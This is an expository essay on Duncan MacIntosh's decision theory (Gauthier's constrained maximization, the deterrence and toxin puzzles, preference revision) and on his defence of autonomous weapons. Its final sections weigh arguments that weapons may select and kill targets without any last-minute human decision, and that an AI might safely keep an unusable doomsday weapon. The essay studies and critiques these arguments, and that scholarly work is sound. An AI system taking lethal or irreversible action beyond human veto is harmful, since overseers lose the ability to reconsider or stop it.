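# Duncan MacIntosh on rational choice and autonomous weapons

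## What problem did Duncan MacIntosh take over from David Gauthier?

Duncan MacIntosh is a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia. He received his doctorate from the University of Toronto in 1986 and has published on rational choice since 1988. Since the mid-2010s he has also defended autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. Dalhousie's staff page, *Duncan MacIntosh*, lists decision theory, metaethics, the philosophy of war and the philosophy of law among his research topics. His work on rational choice began as an argument with David Gauthier, a moral philosopher who tried to show that even an agent with no prior concern for others has reason to keep agreements.

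### Two situations in which a commitment pays

Decision theorists compare options by their expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An option with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. To maximize is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The prevailing view before Gauthier was that an action is rational if the agent believes that it maximizes, and an intention is rational if it is an intention to do such an action. Utility here measures only how far things go as the agent wants. An agent may want good things for others, so a maximizer need not be selfish.

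The prisoner's dilemma makes trouble for this view. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither choice affects the other. Your payoffs are these, and the other agent's mirror them:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

You gain a point by defecting, whatever the other agent does, and the same is true for him. So two maximizers both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

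Promising to cooperate doesn't solve the problem, because each agent would still gain by breaking the promise. Gauthier's argument therefore concerns a longer version of the game, which MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, lays out stage by stage. The agents first pick a strategy for choosing and internalize a disposition to follow it. Then they meet, try to read each other's dispositions, and may exchange promises. Finally, they separate and choose. In this version, an agent's disposition can influence what the other agent does, because the other sees it before acting. Gauthier's argument does not extend to the one-stage game, where neither agent sees the other's disposition.

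The deterrence paradox, which goes back to a 1978 paper by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, has a similar structure. In it, you lead a nuclear power that an enemy is thinking of attacking, and you care only about keeping harm to everyone low. Your best hope of deterring him is to sincerely intend to retaliate, because he can see your character and would know if you were bluffing. But if he attacks anyway, retaliating would only add to the harm, and you have no reputation to protect because the situation will never recur.

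Invented numbers can illustrate the conflict. Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm, retaliation does another 100, and intending to retaliate cuts the chance of attack from 90 percent to 5 percent. The expected harm is then 10 units if you intend to retaliate (5 percent of 200) and 90 if you don't. Yet once the missiles have landed, retaliating does 100 more units of harm than holding back.

*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) divides the puzzle into four questions. Can an agent rationally acquire the intention to retaliate? If she could, would it be rational to act on it? Must the intention and the act be either both rational or both irrational? If so, which one's rationality determines the other's? Kavka thought that whatever the agent does, either her intention or her conduct will be irrational. Gauthier held that the intention and the act are rational or irrational together,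 and that the intention's rationality determines the act's.

### Gauthier's two theories

Gauthier set out this answer in a 1984 article on deterrence and in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that forming an intention is rational if forming it maximizes, and that an action is rational if forming the intention to do it maximized. In the prisoner's dilemma, the disposition with the best prospects is to cooperate with agents who will cooperate when they see that one has it, and to defect against everyone else. Gauthier called agents with this disposition constrained maximizers. They get 2 from each other where ordinary maximizers would get 1. Habitual defectors cannot exploit them, and they can still take 3 from anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Edward McClennen, a philosopher who had a rival theory, explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) that the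 constrained maximizer gains through the opportunities her disposition brings her, not through the choices she then makes.

The same reasoning makes it rational to intend to retaliate and, if deterrence fails, to go ahead. The simplest argument for going ahead is that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, and it is rational to intend retaliation, so retaliation must be rational. MacIntosh says this sounds like inferring that something is true because it would be useful if it were. But he allows that Gauthier has a better argument. An agent who will not act on her policies cannot benefit from having them, because nobody will fear or trust her. So the agent who does best adopts the best policy and sticks to it, and Gauthier thinks we should judge her acts by that policy.

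Some philosophers could accept this for promises but not for nuclear retaliation, and they thought its failure for retaliation refuted it for promises too. Gauthier came to share their view of retaliation. MacIntosh reports that Gauthier adopted a new test in "Assure and Threaten" (1994). Under this test, an agent should form an intention only if they expect that fulfilling it will leave them better off than if they had never formed it, and should fulfil it only if they still expect this when the time comes.

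Gauthier calls an intention that can pass this test an assurance. Suppose the other agent cooperates first because he sees that you will reciprocate. If you then reciprocate, you get 2, whereas you would have got 1 without the intention. A threat fails the test because, on the invented figures above, retaliating after a failed threat brings the harm to 200, whereas it would have been at most 100 if you had never made the threat.

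This result seems welcome because it keeps promises and drops massacres, but it also rules out some commitments that look like ordinary promises. In one of MacIntosh's cases, another agent will make it 80 percent likely that he cooperates first, provided you make it certain that you will cooperate second. One time in five, you will have to cooperate with someone you know has just defected. MacIntosh gives no payoffs for the case, but with those in the table, committing yourself is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, against 1 for mutual defection. Gauthier's later theory still forbids the commitment, because in a fifth of cases you would knowingly take 0 when you would have had 1 without it. Even at 99 percent, where the commitment is worth 1.98, the theory forbids it, since any chance of having to do the self-damaging thing is enough to rule it out.

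Gauthier accepts this consequence. He replies that a rational person cannot always have the intentions it would benefit her to have, because she cannot intend to do what she knows to be irrational. MacIntosh does not think this reply settles much, because it assumes that fulfilling a threat is irrational, and fulfilling a threat is not irrational by the 1986 test.

MacIntosh also does not find the later test clearly more intuitive. Like someone who retaliates, someone who keeps an assurance passes up a better outcome at the last moment, getting 2 for cooperating when she could get 3 for defecting. If keeping the assurance can be rational, it is unclear why retaliating cannot be. The assurer is still better off than if she had never committed herself, but MacIntosh suggests that requiring this in effect means choosing intentions by guarding against the worst outcome instead of by expected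 utility. He calls the comparison "a tough call". His case against Gauthier rests instead on the claims that neither theory makes cooperation rational in the first place and that the 1994 theory contradicts itself.

### The reversion problem

MacIntosh's name for the trouble with cooperation is the reversion problem. A compact statement of it is in MacIntosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*. With the payoffs used here, it goes like this:

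1. Before the other agent has read your character, it maximizes to have a cooperative disposition, because seeing it will lead him to cooperate. You adopt it.
2. He sees it and cooperates.
3. Your disposition has now had all the influence on him that it can have. Its one remaining effect is to make you take 2 when you could take 3.
4. By Gauthier's test, a disposition is rational if having it maximizes. The disposition that maximizes now is one to defect, so you switch.
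5. Rational actions are those that come from rational dispositions. You defect.
6. The other agent can work all this out in advance, so he never cooperates at step 2, and you both end up with 1.

Mark Vorobej had made a parallel objection about retaliation in 1986, arguing that after an attack, a peaceful disposition is the one that maximizes utility. The 1994 theory has the same problem. Once your intention has led the other agent to cooperate, you will do better with an intention to defect. This is true even if you learn nothing new. In *Preference's Progress* (1991), MacIntosh points out that both agents knew all the possible effects from the start, and that the only change is in which effects are still to come.

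Gauthier regarded this kind of reassessment as double counting, since the agent had already weighed the chance of failure when she adopted her disposition. MacIntosh answers that the two calculations consider different possible outcomes. Before the attack, the disposition might have brought about peace, but afterwards it can bring about only retaliation. He then considers some replies Gauthier could make. Gauthier might say that the agent should act on the disposition that was best while the final choice still lay in the future. But just after the attack that choice is still a few minutes away, and a different disposition is already best. Gauthier might also say that she should judge her options by the disposition she has adopted rather than her current preferences. But her only reason to defer to that disposition was that it was rational to have, and by Gauthier's own measure it no longer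 is.

One could also stipulate that the disposition is irrevocable. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that this forces a choice between two readings of *Morals by Agreement*, both supported by the text. On the mechanism reading, a constrained maximizer has given herself something like a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, which makes her cooperate whatever she wants at the time. That would reassure her partners, but she would not be choosing to cooperate, whereas Gauthier holds that she cooperates freely and rationally. MacIntosh compares a man who puts slow poison in someone's soup, then repents and finds there is no antidote. The man killed freely, but made no further choice to kill once the soup was drunk.

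On the preference reading, the agent has come to want to cooperate with people who also want to cooperate. Her cooperation is now voluntary and maximizes the satisfaction of her preferences, but nothing constrains her any more, which is a problem for Gauthier. MacIntosh recommends this reading and draws from it his own proposal, preference revision, in which an agent replaces her preferences when having different ones would best serve her current ones.

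MacIntosh reports one more reply from Gauthier, made in their correspondence. If an agent's commitments would revert, others would know they were empty, so her way of deliberating would not be the one most to her advantage. She would therefore not have followed the theory in the first place.

If Gauthier's test applies once, to a whole way of deliberating, then a way that reverts fails it and step 4 never happens. MacIntosh agrees that a reverting style is not the best one to have, but he objects that Gauthier has not described any other kind. The agent's desires are the same at the end as at the beginning, everything else is judged by those desires, and at the end they favour defecting. Gauthier needs a reason for not running the test again that still counts with the agent at that point. It would have been better for her to be the sort of person who does not run it again, but MacIntosh and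 Gauthier disagree about whether that gives her a reason now. The objection shows that Gauthier's theory is incomplete without such a reason, but leaves open the possibility that there is one.

### The charge of contradiction

The other charge concerns the 1994 theory and relies on the fact that people can acquire intentions indirectly. Suppose that in the deterrence paradox a hypnotist offers to give you desires that would lead you to threaten retaliation sincerely. By Gauthier's rule for actions, you should go to the hypnotist, because going will probably prevent an attack and staying at home invites one. But you would come back with a threat intention, which his rule for intentions forbids, and MacIntosh takes a rule against having an intention to imply a rule against doing what would give it to you. Gauthier's theory would therefore require you both to go and not to go.

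MacIntosh brings the same charge against the older view that rational agents simply maximize, and against Gauthier's 1986 theory, because the reversion problem makes that theory give the same verdicts as the older view. He argues that the hypnotist need only be possible, since a true theory cannot contradict itself even about a merely possible case. A defender could call the result a practical dilemma, of the kind some philosophers tolerate, but the agent would still have no idea what to do.

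The weak point is the step from intentions to the actions that produce them. If someone pays you enough, it might be rational to take a pill that makes you irrational for an hour, but what you do during that hour need not be rational. Gauthier could likewise say that visiting the hypnotist is rational but the intention it produces is not. MacIntosh himself allows something similar for machines. He says it can be rational to arm a device that will retaliate automatically, even if choosing to retaliate would be irrational, because only the arming has to be rational. He can reply that what the device does is nobody's voluntary action, while a person who acts on an implanted intention does act voluntarily. But that difference does not obviously make the visit itself irrational.

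MacIntosh also says the new desires would make the threat rational even by Gauthier's standard, which measures advantage by whatever desires the agent has. If that is right, it is hard to see what would remain irrational under Gauthier's rule, unless the old desires still count.

### McClennen's resolute choice

McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, the view that a rational agent can carry out a plan because she resolved to. He bases this on individual advantage rather than loyalty to a group. Rational people who know they are dealing with other rational people do better for themselves by cooperating.

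In 1989, MacIntosh asked why an agent who still wants the shortest possible time in jail should keep her resolution when breaking it would shorten her sentence. He also worried that a resolution to cooperate lets someone who has made no such resolution exploit her. In "McClennen's Early Co-operative Solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma" (1991) he argued that a resolution cannot make a non-maximizing choice rational.

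The thinking behind this is clearest in two of his other papers from that year. According to MacIntosh, you can justify an action only by saying that you prefer to do it for its own sake or that it will get you something you prefer. A resolution that leaves your preferences as they were gives you neither justification. He also considers accounts of intention on which having one could justify the act, and his answers carry over to resolutions. If a resolution is a promise to yourself, it moves you only if you care about keeping promises, and the agent in the deterrence paradox cares only about harm. If it is a reason in its own right, she has nothing to gain after the attack by continuing to treat it as one. If it consists in having closed your mind to the question, she now has every reason to reopen it, and if she cannot, she is hardly choosing.

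McClennen's best answer, given in a note to his 1988 article, is that the resolute agent never acts against her preferences. He distinguishes her preferences for the actions open to her from her preferences over outcomes "separably considered", meaning apart from the plan that led to them. She ranks 3 above 2 when she considers the outcomes separably. But at the last stage she is choosing between completing a plan she has resolved on and wrecking it, and she may well prefer to complete it. In that case cooperating is the maximizing choice, and MacIntosh's principle does not count against her. McClennen knows that preferences which shift with context are distrusted because of psychologists' work on how the wording of a choice can sway people. He suggests that in some situations such preferences are useful, and hence rational. In later work he added that coordinating one's choices over time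 saves resources which the agent values both when she plans and when she acts.

This meets the objection as stated, but Gauthier got into difficulty by making the same move from "useful" to "rational". A preference for completing the plan is useful while it can still influence the other agent. At the last stage it loses her a point, so keeping it would serve her old wants only if the savings McClennen mentions were worth more than that point. If she keeps it anyway, it must be because her old wants are no longer decisive. MacIntosh thought the 1988 position similar to his own, and said his proposal could be read as an elaboration and defence of it. But he could not tell whether McClennen's agents change their preferences or merely have different ones when the time comes to act. On MacIntosh's view, they have to change their preferences before they make the commitment.

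## Can it be rational to change what one wants in order to keep a promise or a threat?

MacIntosh (1992) argues at length in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* that an agent who changes her preferences before committing herself can keep the commitment without ever acting against what she wants. He keeps the ordinary rule that rational agents maximize, but applies it to what an agent wants as well as to what she does. If different preferences would best serve her present ones, she maximizes by adopting them. When the time comes to act, she maximizes again, on the new preferences.

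A year earlier, MacIntosh had put this as a test. A choice is rational if it best satisfies preferences that are rational to have. Preferences are rational to have if no others would do more to bring about what they are preferences for. A person's first preferences need no justification, since she is born with them. By this test, she should usually keep her preferences, because people who want something tend to pursue it. She should change them only when the wanting itself affects what others do.

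Philosophers have generally recognized three reasons for wanting a thing: it is objectively good, it has a feature you already like, or it would get you something else you want. MacIntosh adds a fourth reason, that the wanting itself might get you something else you want. The leader in the deterrence paradox should want to retaliate because this desire will deter the enemy. But she must want retaliation for its own sake. If she wanted it only to prevent harm, she would stop wanting it once an attack had happened, and the enemy would know that.

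The change should also be as small as possible, so she does not come to like harm. She still wants as little of it as possible, except when someone attacks who could have been deterred by her readiness to retaliate.

### When a threat is worth the risk

Suppose an attack does 50 units of harm and retaliation adds another 50. An attack is certain if you would not retaliate, and 1 percent likely if you would. The new preference then reduces the expected harm from 50 to 1, which is 1 percent of 100. If *p* is the chance of attack without the threat and *q* is the chance with it, changing the preference lowers the expected harm when 100*q* is less than 50*p*, which means the threat has to cut the chance of attack by more than half.

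MacIntosh reaches the same verdict by a less reliable method. He gives refraining from retaliation a value of 50, the harm it avoids once an attack has happened. He compares this with the value, before any attack, of a 99 percent chance of saving 100 harms and a 1 percent chance of suffering 100. His manuscript gives the second value as 97.9 instead of the 98 his figures imply, but this slip is harmless. The comparison, however, mixes a value after the attack with one before it and leaves out *p*. This doesn't change the verdict in his example, because he stipulates that you will be attacked unless you make the threat. But if the threat only cut the chance of attack from 10 percent to 6, it would still score higher by his method, 88 to 50, even though expected harm would rise from 5 to 6.

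The preference to retaliate excludes attackers who could not have been deterred, because punishing them would do harm with no chance of having prevented anything. Suppose you learn after the attack that the enemy's decision was fixed before he could take any notice of you. A preference to retaliate against all attackers would still commit you to punishing him. A preference with the exception deters just as well and risks less. An attack does not by itself show that the attacker was undeterrable, since a threat that cuts the risk of attack to 1 percent will still fail one time in a hundred.

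Gauthier's agent had reason to drop her commitment once it had served its purpose, because her desires had stayed the same. MacIntosh's agent has no such reason, because she no longer wants to minimize harm whatever happens, and going back to her old preferences would stop her from doing what she now wants most. She can still change her preferences again if that would serve her new ones. MacIntosh imagines a paternalist who, after the attack, offers to retaliate on her behalf if she becomes a pacifist. She should accept, because that is now the way to get the retaliation she wants.

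### Promises and the toxin puzzle

MacIntosh shows that when agents in the prisoner's dilemma choose in secret, coming to like mutual cooperation best is not enough to make them keep a promise to cooperate. Say each now values mutual cooperation at 40, defecting against a cooperator at 30, mutual defection at 20 and cooperating alone at 10. If there is an even chance that the other agent will cooperate, cooperating and defecting are both worth 25, so neither agent has a reason to choose one over the other.

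Each agent therefore needs a preference for the act of cooperating with the right sort of person. MacIntosh spells this out as a ranking, because a preference to cooperate with "anyone who prefers to cooperate with me" fails when neither agent yet qualifies. The agent most prefers to defect against people who always defect, people who always cooperate, and anyone who seems likely to defect this time. Mutual cooperation ranks second, and cooperating with anyone who chooses as if he had the same first two preferences ranks third. Two agents with this ranking will cooperate even in secret. They will also exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally, which is awkward for a theory meant to show that it is rational to be moral.

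Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, removes the other agent's choice from the problem. Someone will pay you a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a poison tomorrow. The poison would make you sick for a while, but you do not have to drink it to be paid. By tomorrow you will either have the money or not, so drinking would only make you ill. Since you know this now, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink.

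MacIntosh says you should come to prefer drinking the poison. You then intend to drink it, collect the money, and drink it the next day. In the deterrence case you will probably never have to carry out the threat, whereas here you will certainly have to drink. The bargain is still worth it by your old preferences, because you would accept a bout of nausea for a million dollars. You still avoid nausea in general, except where you had to intend to bring it on to get the money.

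MacIntosh distinguishes finding a sensation unpleasant from preferring not to have it, citing masochists as an example. This is his reply to a possible objection that nausea feels the same whatever led up to it, and that nobody could want it for its own sake. He allows that some people may be unable to acquire the preference. He thinks they have an excuse but fall short of ideal rationality, and that they shouldn't sign a contract for a house expecting the million to pay for it.

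### Corruption, bad faith and objective value

Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis had both considered and rejected changing one's preferences in this way. They thought the leader's other preferences might outweigh a new wish to retaliate, so that acting on it would be irrational. MacIntosh agrees that retaliating would be irrational in that case, but his agent reorders all her preferences, so that she now prefers retaliating against a deterrable attacker to avoiding harm.

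Kavka called even a complete change of this kind a corruption, because the agent ends up acting irrationally by her original preferences. MacIntosh answers that those preferences cannot be the standard, since by that standard she should have given them up. His answer shows that the change was worth making, but not that the old preferences are irrelevant to what she does next. Kavka could say that she had good reason to become someone who would do a pointless and terrible thing, and that doing it would still be pointless and terrible. To block this reply, MacIntosh needs the premise that whether an act is rational depends only on the preferences the agent has when she acts. Theories that base reasons on desires usually include that premise, but Kavka's charge is a reason to doubt it when the agent has changed her desires on purpose.

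The premise does not make every self-alteration rational. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, still counts what someone does under the influence of a pill as irrational if it goes against the desires she has when she acts. Nor does the theory require everyone to change. If a leader cares more about keeping her character than about preventing harm, forming the threat does not maximize for her, and the paradox does not arise.

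MacIntosh also argues that changing one's preferences because it is advantageous need not be bad faith, though it may look like believing something for money. He accepts that believing for money is irrational, because beliefs should be based on evidence, but argues that basic preferences are subject to no such standard. The leader does not deceive herself, since she still believes that retaliation would cause enormous harm and changes only her attitude to that harm.

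This reply is weaker if some things are objectively good or bad and our preferences ought to match. MacIntosh says that the paradox then returns in objective terms, because it is good to have the retaliatory preference and bad to act on it. He suggests that the value of having the preference could make retaliation itself objectively preferable in that situation, much as strong evidence for a claim can outweigh evidence against it. But the usefulness of wanting something is not ordinarily evidence that the thing is good. If a tyrant will spare a village provided I come to want its well poisoned, his offer gives me no evidence that poisoning the well would be good.

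Kavka, who refereed the 1992 paper, also asked why it should matter whether our preferences are satisfied if each is justified only by an earlier one. MacIntosh replies that wanting something for its own sake is the same thing as its mattering to you. You need a reason to change a basic preference, but not to have it in the first place.

MacIntosh gives the case of someone who will hand you a thing you badly want only if you come to want not to have it. Changing your desire may seem an odd way to pursue the thing, since you won't enjoy it once you have it. But he says that rational agents aim to bring about what they want, and need not aim to enjoy it. People make wills knowing they won't be around to see their families inherit.

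### Can wants change like this?

MacIntosh does not think that people can simply decide what to want. On his view, a rational agent's preferences change by themselves when she sees that the change would benefit her, just as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence. He credits the philosopher Howard Sobel with an objection: showing that it would be useful to want something seems to give you a reason to want to want it, but not yet a reason to want it. MacIntosh replies that in these paradoxical situations a reason to want to want something amounts to a reason to want it. If that fails, he says, the agent can arrange some form of conditioning and count its drawbacks along with the risks of the threat.

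The argument from locking in one's behaviour, which MacIntosh added in 2013, is meant to show that the change is rational even without such help:

1. Like arming an automatic device, it can be rational to put on an exoskeleton you can't remove that will force your finger onto the retaliation button. What it later makes you do is not voluntary.
2. Now suppose that the only way to lock in retaliation is a pill or a hypnotist that changes your desires. Using it is rational for the same reason.
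3. This time, what you do later is voluntary, because you act on your own desires. It is also rational, because it maximizes on them.
4. Finally, imagine people whose desires change in this way without any pill. They always do what best serves the desires they have, so there is nothing irrational about them.

MacIntosh concludes that a fully rational person would be like this. Kavka could accept the second step without giving up much, since he already allowed that it could be rational to arrange one's own corruption. He would resist the third, for the reasons he gave against a complete change of preferences. Even if the people in the fourth step are rational, it doesn't follow that the rest of us are irrational for staying as we are. MacIntosh says our lives will probably go worse than theirs, but that might be bad luck. MacIntosh notes that he has yet to answer the arguments against pragmatic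 changes of desire in Elijah Millgram's book *Practical Induction* (1997).

### Reasons that never change

If every rational agent always had to have a certain aim, preference revision would sometimes be forbidden. MacIntosh argues that no aim can be required in this way, extending the charge of contradiction he brought against Gauthier. According to the theories he attacks, an agent must do whatever advances some fixed aim, such as bringing about the best state of the world or obeying universal moral laws, and must never intend to act against it, even conditionally. But whatever the aim is, visiting the hypnotist could advance it by giving her just such an intention, so she would again be required both to go and not to go.

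MacIntosh doesn't think building an exception into the aim would help. Suppose an agent aims to minimize harm, but never by intending to cause it. A demon could make her violate that aim at once unless she did something that would leave her with a conditional intention to violate it later. He concludes that something can remain good even when a rational agent no longer has reason to pursue it.

This argument has the same weak point as the charge against Gauthier, the step from banning an intention to banning whatever produces it. In 2001 MacIntosh considered a defence that rejects this step, on behalf of Thomas Nagel, who had argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons are timeless. MacIntosh replies that acting for a good result involves wanting it, so a duty to bring about good results brings with it a duty to want them, which the visit to the hypnotist would violate. But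 the visit destroys a desire the leader would need later, when she decides whether to retaliate. It is uncomfortable if doing her duty now makes her fail in it then, but that is not obviously a contradiction.

Nagel's own worry was about prudence. If reasons come only from present desires, I could have reason today to work against what I know I will want tomorrow. MacIntosh replies that a rational agent's old and new desires never bind her at the same time. She should act on the old ones until she has reason to change, and only on the new ones once she has changed.

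Future desires can still matter in other ways. You might now want your later self to do well, or you might need to plan around what that self will do. MacIntosh takes from the philosopher David Schmidtz the example of someone who most wants a demanding career but foresees a strong desire for children that would probably ruin it. She should treat that future desire as a fact to plan around and train for something less demanding, because that is a better bet given what she wants now.

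The drawback is that someone who doesn't care about her later self, and doesn't need its help, has no reason to provide for it. MacIntosh accepts this, and says that demanding more prudence would fail to respect the reasons people actually have. He leaves open whether it is rational to act on desires that people acquire simply by growing up, if acquiring them did not serve their earlier desires. He returned to the subject in *Prudence and the Temporal Structure of Practical Reasons* (2003).

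### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The contents are already fixed when you choose. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever is in the closed one, yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave richer than people who take both.

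MacIntosh does not analyse the puzzle in either the 1992 paper or the 2013 paper. In the first, he mentions it only in the title of a book he cites. But in discussing the prisoner's dilemma, he accepts that if neither agent's act can affect the other's, each should do what is better for her whatever the other does. One can extend his view to the puzzle, though he does not do so in these papers. Someone who first hears of the boxes after the prediction should take both, because changing her preferences can no longer affect what is in them. But someone who hears of them beforehand, and knows that the predictor will read her preferences, should come to prefer taking only the closed box and then take it. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking only the closed box yields $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for taking both.

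Functional decision theory, which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, changes the decision rule and leaves the preferences alone. The agent treats her choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also modelled, and picks the output that would have the best results if it occurred both in her own decision and in the predictor's model. She therefore takes only the closed box, even if she first hears of the game after the prediction. She would also carry out some failed threats while still hating the harm, provided the enemy's forecast depended on the same procedure. MacIntosh had rejected this general kind of solution in 1991, while arguing against Gauthier. He thought only preferences can justify an act, so he held that an agent who adopts a rule that goes against her preferences has just become irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that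 their rule does serve her preferences, once she counts the forecast among the things that depend on her choice. MacIntosh's agent counts only what her act can still bring about, so she must change her preferences before anyone reads them.

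## When does MacIntosh think a weapon may kill without a human decision?

A leader who wants to make retaliation certain can change her own preferences, as MacIntosh recommends, or leave it to a machine. In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh (2021) argues that it can be right to leave killing to machines in many other situations too. A fire-and-forget weapon needs no guidance after launch, and an autonomous weapon also picks its own targets.

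### The demand for a last-minute human decision

MacIntosh argues against Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law, among others. Her *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014) proposes a treaty requiring a human to make the final decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". She thinks no human is meaningfully involved in a killing if the computer that carries it out was programmed months or years earlier. She would keep the rule even if engineers could build a computer with a conscience, because nobody can hold a machine to account. But she would allow more automation in defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome.

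The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the United Nations, Christof Heyns (2013) says Asaro thinks the law of war implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, and that any death without one is arbitrary. Asaro also holds that people expect "meaningful human control" of weapons as a matter of public morality. Heyns asked states to suspend work on autonomous weapons while they debated the matter. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) goes further and rejects full autonomy even if machines turn out to choose targets better than people. He considers control meaningful when people make the real decisions, so that someone can answer for mistakes.

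A human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for her approval before each attack, and "on the loop" if it attacks unless she vetoes. Heyns warned in 2013 that the veto may be of little use, because a machine can decide in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor cannot access.

MacIntosh thinks this debate should be about "meaningful moral control" rather than human control. Moral control means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever decides it. He argues that if we had to choose between a bad person who would kill someone undeserving and a good robot that would kill only someone deserving, we would choose the robot. This shows that human control is not always worth having. But in the example, we know in advance which killer is the good one, and people who want a rule requiring human control usually want it because they don't expect to know that.

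### What a second look can cost

MacIntosh supposes that a weapon has followed its program and is about to kill. He asks whether anyone should reconsider or reverse the decision, and whether a person or the weapon should do the reconsidering.

He assumes that the weapon's user is rational and has morally approvable goals. She maximizes moral expected utility, which works like ordinary expected utility except that it measures how morally desirable each outcome is. In war, she also tries to respect three principles:

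- Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that do not discriminate between civilians and fighters. MacIntosh calls it "distinctness" and states it more loosely, as targeting combatants before civilians.
- Necessity allows violence only for important military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

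A second look can lead the user to call off an attack she should have allowed, even though she is free to let it go ahead. In an invented example, 90 of 100 attacks are justified and 10 are mistakes. A user with a recall button stops 5 of the mistakes but, out of hesitation, also stops 9 of the justified attacks. If wrongly attacking is as bad as wrongly holding back, she would do better without the button. If wrongly attacking is twice as bad, she should keep it, because the 5 mistakes she prevents then count as 10, against the 9 justified attacks she stops.

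MacIntosh's first group of cases concerns users who expect their judgment to worsen later. A commander may think most clearly when she launches the weapon and expect to be confused or tempted afterwards. She may also expect horror at the immediate deaths to make her forget the larger number of lives she is trying to save. MacIntosh's example is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, on the traditional account that it saved lives by ending the war. He says that if that account were true, nobody should have radioed the planes to turn back, though he does not endorse the account.

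MacIntosh thinks the commander should still take account of new facts, and should reconsider if she learns that many more people will die than she predicted. But feeling the compassion she expected is not a reason to reconsider, because she allowed for it when she decided.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raises a difficulty for this. Someone may plan a killing that she thinks justice requires, find that she can't face it, and conclude that justice requires mercy instead. She now sees any death as worse than she had thought, though she has learned nothing new about the number of deaths. If she had already launched a weapon that nobody can recall, she couldn't act on her change of mind.

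MacIntosh replies that we should keep some weapons recallable for this reason, or build machines that can learn from the experience themselves. But a user who already knows the horror of killing may have no reason to expect to learn anything more. The mere possibility of learning something can't be enough reason to hold back, or nobody could ever act. She can also learn afterwards by visiting the scene, studying film, and talking to witnesses and the families of the dead.

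Learning afterwards may help the next target, but it can't help the one already killed. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a later reluctance will be squeamishness or insight, since both feel like being unable to go through with it. Leveringhaus (2022) points out in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that soldiers have often declined to fire even under orders, and that pity can be a good reason to spare someone they have every right to kill. Once a fully autonomous weapon is launched, no one can spare the target in this way. Leveringhaus thinks such weapons would have to save a lot of lives to make up for this loss, but doesn't think it rules them out.

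### Threats that a machine can carry out

In these cases, the attack can still do the good it is supposed to do, even at the last moment, so the reversion problem does not arise. It does arise in what MacIntosh calls "resolute choice cases", where the user commits herself to launching a weapon, and to not recalling it, if the enemy refuses some demand. She does this to influence him, so if he refuses, the commitment has failed.

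MacIntosh mentions Gauthier's reason for going ahead but prefers his own, which is that the user has come to care more about carrying out the strategy than about whatever led her to adopt it. His defence of autonomous weapons relies on preference revision at this point.

A doomsday machine deters attack by retaliating automatically, with nobody able to stop it. As in his argument about locking in one's behaviour, MacIntosh holds that only arming the machine has to be rational, and he adds that arming it may also be moral. He cites the weapons of mutually assured destruction as an example, saying that they will activate whatever happens. On O'Connell's account, however, a person decides whether to launch an intercontinental missile, which becomes impossible to recall only after launch.

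If MacIntosh is right about preferences, a fully rational leader has less need of such a machine, because she can come to want retaliation and still notice that an alarm is false. In the earlier figures for the deterrence paradox, a sincere threat cut expected harm from 90 units to 10. A machine that also had a 10 percent chance of retaliating when nobody had attacked would add nearly 10 more, even if the other side never fired back. The total of nearly 20 is still far lower than with no threat, but about twice as high as with a leader who can recognize a false alarm. The machine makes more sense for leaders who can't change what they want, or can't convince an enemy that they have.

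MacIntosh also considers a weapon so destructive that nobody could ever use it lawfully. He thinks it could still be right to threaten its use, if the threat does a great deal of good and is almost certain never to be carried out. There must also be very little chance of accident or abuse, and he suggests that an enormously sophisticated AI might keep the weapon more safely than people would. It would be very difficult to establish beforehand that the risk of accident or abuse is that low, because nobody could safely observe the failures that matter most.

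### Bullets, radio links and landmines

Some weapons, such as bullets, can't be recalled once fired, so a rule requiring a human decision at the moment of impact would forbid guns. Other weapons could be recallable, but only through a radio link that an enemy might use to take them over.

O'Connell's rule does not forbid guns, because she asks only for a decision close in time to the impact. MacIntosh says that a weapon that strikes after seconds differs only in degree from one that strikes after years. But more can change in a year than in a second, so it is more likely that the user ought to reconsider by MacIntosh's own test. So someone who accepts his theory could still adopt something like O'Connell's rule as a precaution.

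Landmines can kill long after they are laid, and people often cite them against views like his. MacIntosh answers that the trouble with landmines is that their users laid them without any way to deactivate them, though they could predict that they would need to reconsider them when the fighting stopped, if not before. He doesn't think the trouble is that they go off without a human decision. He would accept mines that decay into something harmless, or that their owners can switch off and collect after the war. Until the war ends, he thinks such mines can be fire-and-forget, especially if only the enemy has any reason to go near them. He would even use an autonomous weapon to guard a remote power station if there were too few people to do it.

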